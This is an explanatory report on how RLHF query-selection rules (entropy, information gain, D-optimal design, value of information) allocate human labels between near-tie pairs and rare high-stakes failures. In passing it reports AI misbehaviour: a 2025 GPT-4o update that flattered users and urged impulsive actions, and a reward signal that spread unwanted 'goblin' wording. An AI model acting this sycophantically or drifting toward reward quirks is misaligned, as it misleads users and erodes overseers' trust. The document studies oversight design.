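# Do informative comparison queries spend oversight on near-ties and miss high-stakes cases?

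## Comparison labels, query selection and stakes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or care with a dangerous request. Every judgement takes time and money, so researchers have built methods to select the pairs whose judgements should be most informative for training. Many of these methods select pairs whose verdict is hard to predict. But a verdict can be hard to predict because the two outputs are almost equally good, in which case it may hardly matter which one wins. The worry is that limited human attention goes to such pairs while rare and serious failures get none.

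### From comparisons to behaviour

The basic unit of data is the comparison, a label that records which of two answers to a prompt (or which of two behaviours) a judge prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, since political positions change. The judge preferred the second answer. Developers collect comparisons in large part because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

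Comparisons then serve to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts preference. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair is the reward gap. To turn a gap into a prediction about the judge, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

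$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\text{gap})}$$

Here the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that the first answer is preferred, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to deep neural networks, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

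Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The amount one label changes the score gap is proportional to one minus the probability that the reward model had assigned to the judge's choice. That difference is 0.02 if the model had given the choice 98%, 0.5 on a coin-flip pair whichever way the judge goes, and 0.98 if the judge goes against a 98% prediction. A label therefore changes the gap far more when it overturns a confident prediction than when it confirms one, but nobody knows beforehand which confident predictions a judge would overturn.

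In the last stage, the reward model replaces the judge. It scores the system's answers to many prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, but a slight bias in the scores can still become a pattern in the answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the pattern spread to answers outside the nerdy setting. One mention of a goblin is harmless, but a preference that looks negligible in a single pair applies to every later answer of the same kind.

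Reward no longer comes only from human comparisons. AI models now do some of the judging, and automatic checkers can mark mathematics and code as right or wrong. Liu and colleagues treat these checkers as a complement to RLHF because they do not measure safety, tone or general helpfulness. Preference data are still used to train frontier models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists them among the model's training text.

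### The selection loop

Collecting labels took considerable human effort from the start. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare each pair of one- or two-second video clips, and the researchers still had to manage with feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Labels take more effort when the judgement requires expertise. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the example of medical assistance, where each label may require a specialist's knowledge and careful thought.

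In active learning, the learning algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. For comparisons, this runs as a loop. The developer builds a pool of unlabelled pairs, a selection rule (also called an acquisition function) scores each pair, a judge labels the highest-scoring pairs, and the reward model trains on the new labels before the next round.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses this loop. A language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which makes 120 pairs. The reward model has a hundred variants, which share most of their network but started from different random weights at the output end. Each variant predicts the winner of every pair, and the system sends the judge the pair on which the predictions vary most. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts.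 With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a conventional one that used 200,000.

That result needs two qualifications. A larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulated the judge. The conventional system also collected all its comparisons on answers from the starting model before updating it, so part of the saving comes from updating the model during labelling rather than from choosing pairs well.

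The 2017 method chose its pairs in much the same way, by disagreement within a small group of reward models. Christiano and colleagues called this "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. They wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, meaning how much the label can be expected to improve the system's later decisions, but they left that to future work. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) found that rules based on uncertainty often beat random choice, though random choice was competitive in some experiments. They considered it an open question which rule suits which situation.

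### Two reasons why a label is hard to predict

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a neat way of separating two kinds of uncertainty. Head or tail? If the question is about the next toss of a fair coin, the best anyone can do is 50%, and watching more tosses does not help. If the question is what the Swahili word *kichwa* means, someone who knows no Swahili is also at 50%, but a dictionary would settle the matter in seconds. (It means head.)

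Comparisons have both kinds of uncertainty. Label noise (aleatoric uncertainty) is randomness in the judge's answer that more data would not remove, like the coin. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is ignorance about the true reward gap that more data would reduce, like the Swahili word. A single reward model's prediction of 50% could reflect either kind, but ten reward models can help distinguish them. If all ten predict 50%, the pair is probably a real toss-up. If five predict 95% and five predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but at least five of them are badly wrong and a label would help to show which.

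Asghari and colleagues give an example of each kind of pair. The task in the prompt is to classify the sentiment of a remark about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers as negative or positive. Among all possible pairs of sixteen answers, their rule ranked "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." last, because the hundred predictions barely differed. It ranked "positive" against "Neutral." first. These two answers differ in meaning, and the reward model had not yet learned which one judges favour.

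The boundary between the two kinds can move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that cases that look random may separate cleanly once their description includes another feature. Suppose judges split evenly over a pair because nurses prefer one answer and patients the other. A reward model with no information about the judge can only treat the split as noise, but one that takes the judge's background as an input can learn which answer each group prefers.

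Researchers disagree about what this implies for selection. Zhao and Jun build their method on the intuition that near-ties, pairs with a reward gap close to zero, are the most ambiguous and therefore worth asking about. Kaufmann and colleagues object to one popular rule, which picks pairs by the average unpredictability of the forecasts, because it favors the pairs with the most random answers, which are also the hardest for a person to judge. They differ partly because Zhao and Jun want to rank every pair in the pool correctly, and close pairs are the most likely to be ranked wrongly. Zhao and Jun weight every pair equally, regardless of how much harm a wrong ranking would do.

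### Closeness is not stakes

The stakes of a pair are the harm done if the system acts on a wrong ranking of it. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model instead measures how reliably judges choose one answer over the other, so harm affects the gap only to the extent that it affects their choices.

A near-tie can still be high-stakes, because actual scores are estimates from a limited number of labels, and the judges who provide those labels miss things. Two answers can get the same score because they are equally good, because the reward model has not yet learned the difference, or because the judge cannot see it. If scores measured everything of value, including harm, either ranking of a truly tied pair would be fine, and near-ties would be trivial.

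The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are nearly tied, and the choice between them is trivial. Other near-ties have high stakes. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and two answers are identical except that a misplaced decimal point in one makes the dose ten times too high. A judge without medical training may well find them equally good, and the reward model, which learns from such judges, may give them nearly the same score. Following the wrong answer could poison the child.

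Pairs that look clear also vary in stakes. Almost any judge who knows the news would pick the answer that names Ramaphosa over the one that names Zuma. The stakes are low because a system that got this wrong would mislead a curious user about a fact that is easy to look up. The stakes are higher when a user has written a furious message to a relative and asks whether to send it. One answer tells the user they are right and should send it at once, and the other suggests waiting a day. If users are the judges, the flattering answer may win by a wide margin.

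Something close to this happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Results from a small user trial before the launch looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

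Judges of other kinds make similar mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a wrong answer for sounding confident. A selection rule based on uncertainty is unlikely to select such a pair, because the reward model is confident in the wrong preference. Even if the rule did select it, another label from the same sort of judge would only confirm the error.

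### Three questions, and two ways to miss a failure

The title of this report therefore contains three separate questions:

1. Do selection rules in fact choose near-ties?
2. Are near-ties trivial?
3. Does choosing them leave serious failures unlabelled?

These questions can have different answers. If selection rules choose near-ties but many of those are like the painkiller doses, the labels are useful, provided the judge can tell the two answers apart. If most of the near-ties are trivial, the labels are wasted, but whether a serious failure goes unnoticed still depends on the size of the budget and on whether anyone is looking for failures by other means.

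Oversight can also miss a serious failure in two ways. The failure may be in the candidate pool, but in a pair that the selection rule ranks too low to send to a judge, or it may never enter the pool. Pools typically consist of what the system produces during training, on prompts the developer already has. The rule of Asghari and colleagues picks among answers to a given prompt, and they list picking the prompts as future work. Twenty thousand prompts with sixteen answers each make 320,000 candidate answers. A failure that occurs once in a million answers has roughly a 73% chance of never appearing among them. At the same rate, it would occur about a thousand times in a billion requests.

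Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* from this mismatch. A model may behave safely throughout a small test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Training can widen the mismatch because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a system that optimises for the reward model may drift towards outputs that were rare or absent in the labelled data. A better selection rule can pick out a failure that was ranked low in the pool, but finding failures that are missing from the pool takes red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs on which the system fails harmfully.

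## Theory: what information-based selection scores reward

Whether a selection rule favours near-ties depends on its formula for scoring pairs. Three invented pairs help compare the formulas. Suppose a developer has trained a hundred reward models on the same labels, and each is equally likely to be right.

- Pair A: 50 models put the reward gap at +0.1 and 50 put it at −0.1.
- Pair B: 50 models put the gap at +2 and 50 put it at −2.
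- Pair C: 98 models put the gap at +4 and two put it at −4.

Pair A is a near-tie no matter which models are right. In pair B, one answer is clearly better and a judge would choose it 88% of the time, but the developer doesn't know which one it is. Pair C looks settled, but there is a 2% chance that the developer has the preference backwards.

### Predictive entropy

The simplest rule picks the pair whose next label is hardest to predict. The average of the models' predicted probabilities that the judge prefers the first answer, $\bar p$, is the overall forecast, and predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the label is under that forecast:

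$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

Entropy, measured here in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is 0 when the forecast is certain and peaks at about 0.69 when the forecast is 50%. The rule therefore picks the pairs with forecasts closest to 50%. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point this out in *Reviving The Classics*, which compares eight scoring rules for reward models.

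For pair A, half the models predict 52.5% and half predict 47.5%. For pair B, half predict 88% and half predict 12%. Both averages are 50%, so both pairs score 0.69. No formula based on $\bar p$ alone could separate them, because averaging removes the disagreement between the models. Pair C has a forecast of 96% and scores 0.16.

A developer with only one reward model cannot measure disagreement between models. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate uncertainty about rewards, lists methods that treat the margin between two scores as the uncertainty, without estimating how wrong the scores might be.

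### Volume removal

Robotics researchers have often used a rule called volume removal. The developer starts with many candidate reward functions and asks the question whose answer should eliminate the largest share of them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal could lead the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because either answer, taken at face value, rules out half the speeds. But the user can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is little better than a guess.

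The problem is in the formula. Suppose a question offers $K$ options, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average forecast that the judge picks option $k$. That answer would remove a share $1-\bar p_k$ of the total weight on the candidate reward functions. Weighting each possible answer by its probability gives the expected volume removed:

$$V = \sum_k \bar p_k (1-\bar p_k) = 1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$$

The forecasts add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at $1/K$, when they are all equal. No question can therefore score above $1 - 1/K$. If the judge sees $K$ copies of the same option, each copy has a probability of $1/K$ under every reward function, so the question scores exactly $1 - 1/K$. As Bıyık and colleagues prove, a question with identical options therefore gets the maximum score, even though its answer contains no information.

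With two options, the score becomes $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It peaks at a forecast of 50% and falls symmetrically on both sides, as entropy does, so volume removal and predictive entropy rank any set of pairs in the same order. Pairs A and B both score 0.50, and pair C scores 0.07.

Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal still worked because the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the true maximum. Adding an "about equal" answer also stops identical options from being the best possible question. Even so, people in their user study saw several pairs they could not tell apart.

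### Information gain

Information gain corrects for the judge's own randomness. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wrote it in the form that most later work uses, under the name BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). If $p_i$ is the prediction of reward model $i$,

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_i)$$

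The subtracted average measures label noise, the unpredictability that would remain if the developer knew which model was right. The remainder comes from disagreement between the models. Houlsby and colleagues show that this remainder equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the model's parameters. That makes the score much easier to compute, because a comparison has only two possible labels while a model may have millions of parameters.

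When the options are identical, every model predicts 50%, so both parts of the formula equal 0.69 and the information gain is zero. Information gain can't be negative, because the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Identical options therefore get the lowest possible score, whereas volume removal gives them the highest. Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain for this reason, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal.

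In pair A, the forecast has an entropy of 0.693 and each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.692, so the information gain is about 0.001. In pair B, each model is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.37, and the information gain is 0.33. In pair C, the information gain is 0.07.

These numbers follow from how the developer updates after a single label, giving more weight to the models that predicted it well. In pair A, one label moves the weight on the favoured side from 50% to 52.5%, and in pair B it moves from 50% to 88%. In pair C, the label is the expected one 96% of the time and changes almost nothing. The other 4% of the time, it raises the weight on a reversed preference from 2% to 53%.

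So information gain drops pair A but still ranks pair B well above pair C. A developer who is already 98% sure of the preference in pair C has little left to learn on average. Even an infallible judge could supply only 0.10 nats about it, compared with 0.69 for pair B.

Pair C's score also depends on how realistically the developer estimates the chance of error. If the models gave the reversal a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%, the information gain would fall from 0.07 to 0.004. If all hundred models predicted a gap of +4, the gain would be zero however wrong they were, and a better formula couldn't make up for their shared mistake. *RewardUQ* finds that model size and initialization matter most for how well uncertainty-aware reward models perform.

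Houlsby and colleagues compared entropy and information gain on artificial data with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes. Entropy-based selection did badly because it ignored the noise. On many real datasets it did as well as information gain, and they inferred that those datasets had little noise. If judges never erred, the subtracted average would be zero and the two scores would be identical.

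The same balance appears in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a designer wants to find someone's favourite shade of blue by showing two shades at a time. The designer is least sure which shade the person will pick when the midpoint between the two is the designer's current best guess of the favourite. The person answers most reliably when the shades are some distance apart. Nadagouda and colleagues also assume that people struggle to compare things that have almost nothing in common, so their best pairs are neither too close nor too far apart. Without that assumption, a common version of the model favours pairs that are far apart.

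### A shortcut: label noise times disagreement

The mean and variance of the gap are enough to approximate the information gain from one pair well. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, where they tune a game controller's vibration to each user's taste over 40 comparisons. With the Bradley-Terry model, the calculation reduces to a short formula.

Let the gap have mean $m$ and variance $v$ across the reward models, and let $p$ be the predicted probability at the mean gap. As the gap changes, $p$ changes at the rate $p' = p(1-p)$. Expanding both parts of the information gain around $m$, and keeping terms up to the variance, gives:

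$$H(\bar p) \approx H(p) + \tfrac{1}{2} v\, H'(p)\, p''$$

$$\text{average of } H(p_i) \approx H(p) + \tfrac{1}{2} v \left[ H'(p)\, p'' + H''(p)\,(p')^2 \right]$$

Most terms cancel in the subtraction. Since $H''(p) = -1/[p(1-p)]$, the result is

$$\text{information gain} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2} v\, H''(p)\,(p')^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, v$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single label, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a tie. The factor $v$ is the models' disagreement about the gap. A near-tie always has $p(1-p)$ close to its maximum, so its total score depends on $v$.

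Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, derive a more general version for models with many parameters. For one pair it becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln[1 + p(1-p)v]$, which the simple product never falls below. They warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when data are scarce or when the plausible parameters form separate clusters. The three pairs give an idea of the error:

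| Pair | Predictive entropy | Volume removal | Information gain | Shortcut, ½·p(1−p)·v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The shortcut is almost exact for pair A and about 50% too high for pair B. For pair C, it gives less than a fifth of the true value. Kirsch and Gal's logarithm lowers pair B's score to 0.35, close to the correct figure, but leaves pair C's at 0.01. Developers who use either version therefore give even lower priority to confident rankings that have a small chance of being badly wrong.

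### Fisher information and optimal design

Statisticians who plan experiments reached nearly the same score by another route. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity, and its inverse is roughly the variance of the resulting estimate. Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of features that the network has extracted from the text. If $x$ is the difference between the features of the two answers, one label carries this much information about the weights:

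$$p(1-p)\, x x^\top$$

Take a model with a single feature, such as accuracy. Let $w$ be the weight that judges give to accuracy and $d$ the difference in accuracy between the answers, so that the gap is $g = wd$. The Fisher information about $w$ is

$$d^2 p(1-p) = \frac{g^2 p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

A comparison gives no information about $w$ at an exact tie, because two equally accurate answers get equal scores however much judges care about accuracy. The information also vanishes at very large gaps, because everyone chooses the same answer.

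The expression peaks where its logarithm stops rising, which gives $2/g = 2p - 1$. This holds at a gap of about 2.4, where one side wins about 92% of the time. With $w = 1$, the information is 0.44 at the peak, 0.28 at a gap of 4, and only 0.0025 at a gap of 0.1. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward. They compare a very one-sided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

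*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the Fisher information in one label about the gap itself as $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow the gap. If the judge has no other bias, this is highest at an exact tie. This result and the earlier one are both correct because they concern different unknowns. A judge's choices on a near-tie measure the gap in that pair well, but if the two answers have almost the same features, knowing the gap precisely does little to improve predictions about other pairs.

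With many features, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the developer must choose how to summarise it. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any predicted gap. If $M$ is the information collected so far, adding one pair changes the determinant as follows:

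$$\det\left[M + p(1-p)\,xx^\top\right] = \det(M)\,\left[1 + p(1-p)\,v\right], \quad v = x^\top M^{-1} x$$

Here $v$ is approximately the variance of the pair's gap given the labels so far. A developer who adds pairs one at a time under D-optimal design therefore picks the pair with the largest $p(1-p)v$, which ranks pairs in the same order as the shortcut for information gain. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses this identity to avoid computing a large determinant for every candidate.

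They also point out that some earlier designs approximate the judge's choices with a straight line and so leave out $p(1-p)$. Such a design depends only on the features, so it gives near-ties no advantage and may even pick pairs on which every judge would agree.

Liu and colleagues choose the judge as well as the pair, and prove that the most consistent judge is not always the most informative. Their formula multiplies the information by $\beta^2$ and replaces the gap with $\beta g$ when calculating $p$. For a given pair, the information peaks when $\beta g$ is about 2.4. A less consistent judge can be more informative on a pair with a large gap, because how often that judge errs helps to show how large the gap is. On a pair with a gap of 0.1, the best judge would have a $\beta$ of about 24, so the most consistent judges available are best used on near-ties.

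### Ranking every pair correctly

Zhao and Jun's goal of ranking every pair correctly, with a guarantee of high probability, leads to a different formula. A pair is finished once the confidence interval for its gap lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Their design spreads labels over the pairs so as to make the worst value of this ratio as small as possible:

$$\frac{\text{standard error of the estimated gap}}{|\text{true gap}|}$$

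G-optimal design has a similar numerator but no denominator, so it treats an uncertain gap near 5 like an equally uncertain gap near 0. Dividing by the gap gives small gaps higher priority, because an error of 1 could change the winner when the gap is 0.1 but not when it is 5.

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. After each round it removes pairs with an estimated gap above a threshold, and then halves the threshold. Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler rule, which always labels the pair with the largest value of

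$$\text{half-width of the confidence interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This rule would start with pair B, whose gap is much more uncertain than pair A's, but it would finish with B quickly. Suppose the developer keeps asking about a pair until one answer is 98% likely to be the better one. Pair B reaches that point when one answer leads by two votes, which takes 2.5 labels on average, while pair A needs a lead of forty votes, which takes about 770 labels. For small gaps, the number of labels needed grows as one over the square of the gap.

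Zhao and Jun prove a similar result for a whole pool. They consider $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one near-tie with gap $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, and their simple rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With a hundred pairs and a near-tie of 0.01, these come to a million and 10,100 labels. Even under the simple rule, about 99% of the labels go to the near-tie, where judges split 50.25% to 49.75%.

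The labels go to near-ties because the goal requires it, so a better algorithm would not avoid this. Zhao and Jun prove that, if the gaps are not too large, the main part of the number of labels their first algorithm needs is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. No number of labels could resolve an exact tie, and their analysis assumes that none exists.

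Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than pick a winner. If it identifies the best of three answers but misorders the other two, a measure based only on the winner won't detect the error. This argument is fair when later training uses the whole ranking. But the goal weights all pairs equally, so an error on pair A counts as much as one on pair B, even though the answers in B are twenty times further apart. Zhao and Jun leave open how better reward-model performance affects the final language model.

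### When near-ties score highest

Of these rules, only Zhao and Jun's select near-ties because of their stated goal. Predictive entropy and volume removal select pairs with forecasts of 50%, which include both real near-ties and open questions like pair B. The share of near-ties grows as labels accumulate, because open questions drop from the top of the list once judges answer them, but real near-ties stay. One label on pair B moves the forecast for the next label from 50% to 79% for whichever answer won, while one label on pair A leaves it at 50.1%. The opposite rule, which Shen and colleagues call maximum difference, selects the pairs with the largest predicted gaps and so avoids near-ties.

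Information gain and D-optimal design favour near-ties under two conditions. One is that the uncertainty about the score gap, measured by the variance $v$, is about the same for every pair. Then $v$ doesn't affect the order, and $p(1-p)$ ranks the closest pairs highest. This can happen when each item has its own separate score and has appeared in a similar number of comparisons, because no shared features make some gaps more uncertain than others.

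*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case with separate scores, in which teachers rank essays by comparing two at a time. An entropy-based rule recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise, but a rule that aims to spread the scores apart relative to their uncertainty did better at the highest noise. Near-ties matter more in such a task because the teachers want the whole ranking. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking. Near-random labels may therefore do more harm by using up the budget than by corrupting the result.

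The other condition is that the two answers differ greatly in ways that cancel out. Suppose one answer is much more accurate, the other is much shorter, and judges value the two advantages equally. The gap is zero, but $x$ is large. Until the developer knows how judges trade accuracy against brevity, the variance of the gap is also large, so the pair gets a high score. Its label helps predict many other choices between accurate and short answers. Two answers that differ by a single synonym may also have a gap of zero, but their features are almost the same, so they rank near the bottom by information gain.

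None of these formulas contains a term for stakes. Houlsby and colleagues describe information-based selection as "agnostic to the decision task at hand", and they see this partly as an advantage. A developer may not know in advance which errors will be serious, or may want one model to serve many purposes, and calculating the expected loss from errors can take far more computation.

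## Theory: selection scores that count the cost of error

A selection score can include stakes only if it refers to a decision that the label might change. For a comparison, that decision is which of the two answers the system should prefer. The value of information is the expected harm of the best choice the developer can make now, minus the expected harm of the best choice after seeing the label:

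$$\text{value} = \min_a E[\text{harm}(a)] - E_{\text{label}}\left[\min_a E[\text{harm}(a) \mid \text{label}]\right]$$

Here $a$ is the answer the system prefers. The idea is decades old. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) credits Howard with laying its groundwork in decision theory, and Raiffa and Schlaifer with defining it for choosing the best of several options from noisy measurements.

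### One label on each pair

The same three pairs illustrate this: the near-tie A (a gap of ±0.1), the open question B (±2) and the seemingly settled C (+4, with a 2% chance of −4). Suppose preferring the worse answer does 1 unit of harm in A or B but 1,000 in C, perhaps because C concerns a child's medicine.

For pairs like these the value of one label has a short form. Let $h$ be the harm of a wrong choice, $q$ the probability that the developer's current choice is wrong, and $e$ the probability that the judge picks the worse answer. A label helps only if it contradicts the current choice and the developer switches. Switching corrects a mistake with probability $q(1-e)$ and creates one with probability $(1-q)e$, so the net benefit is

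$$h\left[q(1-e) - (1-q)e\right] = h(q - e)$$

If this is negative, the developer does better to ignore the label, which then has zero value. A single label therefore has value only if the current choice is more likely than the judge to be wrong.

| Pair | Harm $h$ | Current choice wrong, $q$ | Judge wrong, $e$ | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 47.5% | 0.025 |
| B | 1 | 50% | 11.9% | 0.38 |
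| C | 1,000 | 2% | 1.8% | 2.0 |

Predictive entropy ranks pair C last, information gain ranks it second, and value of information ranks it first, with the near-tie last. This last ranking is due to the harm figure. At a harm of 1, a label on pair C would be worth only 0.002, and pair C overtakes pair B only once its harm is about 190 times as large.

### When one label is worth nothing

Pair C's chance of a reversed preference is 2%, just above the 1.8% needed for a single label to change the decision. If that chance were 1%, a label contradicting the developer's choice would raise it to only 36%, which is not enough to justify switching. No single label could then change the decision, so a label's value would be exactly zero, even if the harm were a million.

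Two labels together are worth about 9.3. If both contradict the current choice, the chance of a reversal rises to 97% and the developer switches. The developer needs the second label only if the first contradicts the current choice, so the check takes 1.03 labels on average. A rule that scores labels one at a time would never select the first, so it can miss rare, serious cases just as an information score can.

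Economists have known about this problem since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that each action is best for a range of beliefs, so if the current belief lies well inside that range, information that barely moves it is worthless. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that value of information does not always have diminishing returns, since it may take several observations to justify a change of action. For the original pair C, which has a 2% chance of reversal, the first label is worth 2 and the second adds 17.

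Comparisons are especially prone to this because each label has only two possible outcomes. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) likens a single success-or-failure experiment to judging a baseball player after one turn at bat. The remedy it describes is to calculate the value of $k$ repeats of each experiment, divide by $k$, and rank the experiments by their highest average. For the 1% version of pair C, the highest average is 4.7 per label, reached with two labels, which puts the pair back above pair B.

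The remedy can still leave serious cases unlabelled when the budget is small. Suppose a developer has ten pairs like the 1% version of pair C and must request ten labels at once. Getting one label on each pair is worth nothing, while getting two labels on each of five pairs is worth about 47 but leaves five equally dangerous pairs unlabelled. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found the same pattern in the search for the best of many identical-looking options, where it is often better to ignore some of them completely.

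A cruder score, information gain multiplied by harm, avoids the zero. It is 36 for the 1% version of pair C and 0.33 for pair B. Although this score is not an expected reduction in harm, it includes the value of a contrary first label, after which the developer would know that a second label is worth collecting.

These calculations also assume that the two mistakes in pair C do equal harm. Suppose instead that wrongly using the favoured answer could poison a child, a harm of 1,000, while wrongly using the other only makes the system slightly less helpful, a harm of 1. With a 1% chance of reversal, the favoured answer has an expected harm of 10 and the cautious one 0.99. The developer should choose the cautious answer before collecting any label. A label is then worth 0.79, because the favoured answer becomes safe enough to use if a judge prefers it. A reward model that only predicts preferences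 cannot guide this choice because it doesn't estimate either harm.

### The knowledge gradient

Researchers who search for the best drug, material or design call the value of one more experiment the knowledge gradient. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, work out an exact formula for comparisons. If $f(x)$ is the unknown utility of option $x$, the score for comparing $x_1$ with $x_2$ is

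$$P(x_1 \text{ wins}) \max_x E[f(x) \mid x_1 \text{ wins}] + P(x_2 \text{ wins}) \max_x E[f(x) \mid x_2 \text{ wins}] - \max_x E[f(x)]$$

The maximum covers every available option, so a label can be valuable because it reveals that some third option is best. When $x_1$ wins, the estimate for another option rises if that option's utility is positively correlated with the winner's lead over the loser. Earlier researchers approximated this update because a comparison turns a bell-shaped belief into a skewed one. Wu and Gardner noticed that statisticians already had a formula for the mean of that skewed distribution.

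The older approximation scores a pair by the expected utility of its better member, which is equivalent to assuming the judge never errs. It tends to choose two options very close to the estimated best. The exact version avoids such pairs because it accounts for noise in the judge's answers.

In tests with simulated judges, the exact version beat every alternative on five of six problems when noise was low, and it stayed competitive when noise was high. Wu and Gardner also show a case where it did slightly worse than the approximation, in which the judge made no errors but the formula assumed a fixed amount of noise. After 50 comparisons, the exact version's choice fell 0.0191 short of the best possible utility, against 0.0182 for the approximation's. The near-ties it had avoided were useful there because the judge could answer them correctly, which separated the leading candidates.

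The knowledge gradient measures the loss from an error in utility, which it learns from the comparisons. This handles trivial near-ties well but may not capture stakes. If loss is measured only by the reward gap, a wrong choice loses 0.1 in pair A, 2 in pair B and 4 in pair C. One label is then worth 0.0025, 0.76 and 0.008, respectively. Pair A still comes last, but pair B now scores about 95 times as high as pair C because the reward gap does not reflect the thousandfold harm.

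### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) raise a different objection to information scores in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. A robot learns how a user weighs features such as speed and distance from other cars, but many different weights lead to the same best path. Learning the weights precisely may therefore not improve the robot's behaviour.

They define regret as a ratio of costs. Let $P$ be the best path under weights $w^P$, let $c(P, w^Q)$ be its cost to a user whose true weights are $w^Q$, and let $c^*(w^Q)$ be the lowest cost that user could have had:

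$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c^*(w^Q)}$$

If a delivery robot takes a route that costs the user 30 when the best one would have cost 10, the regret is 3. The selection rule adds up the regret in both directions and multiplies it by the probability of each set of weights, given the answers so far:

$$\Pr(w^P)\,\Pr(w^Q)\,\left[r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)\right]$$

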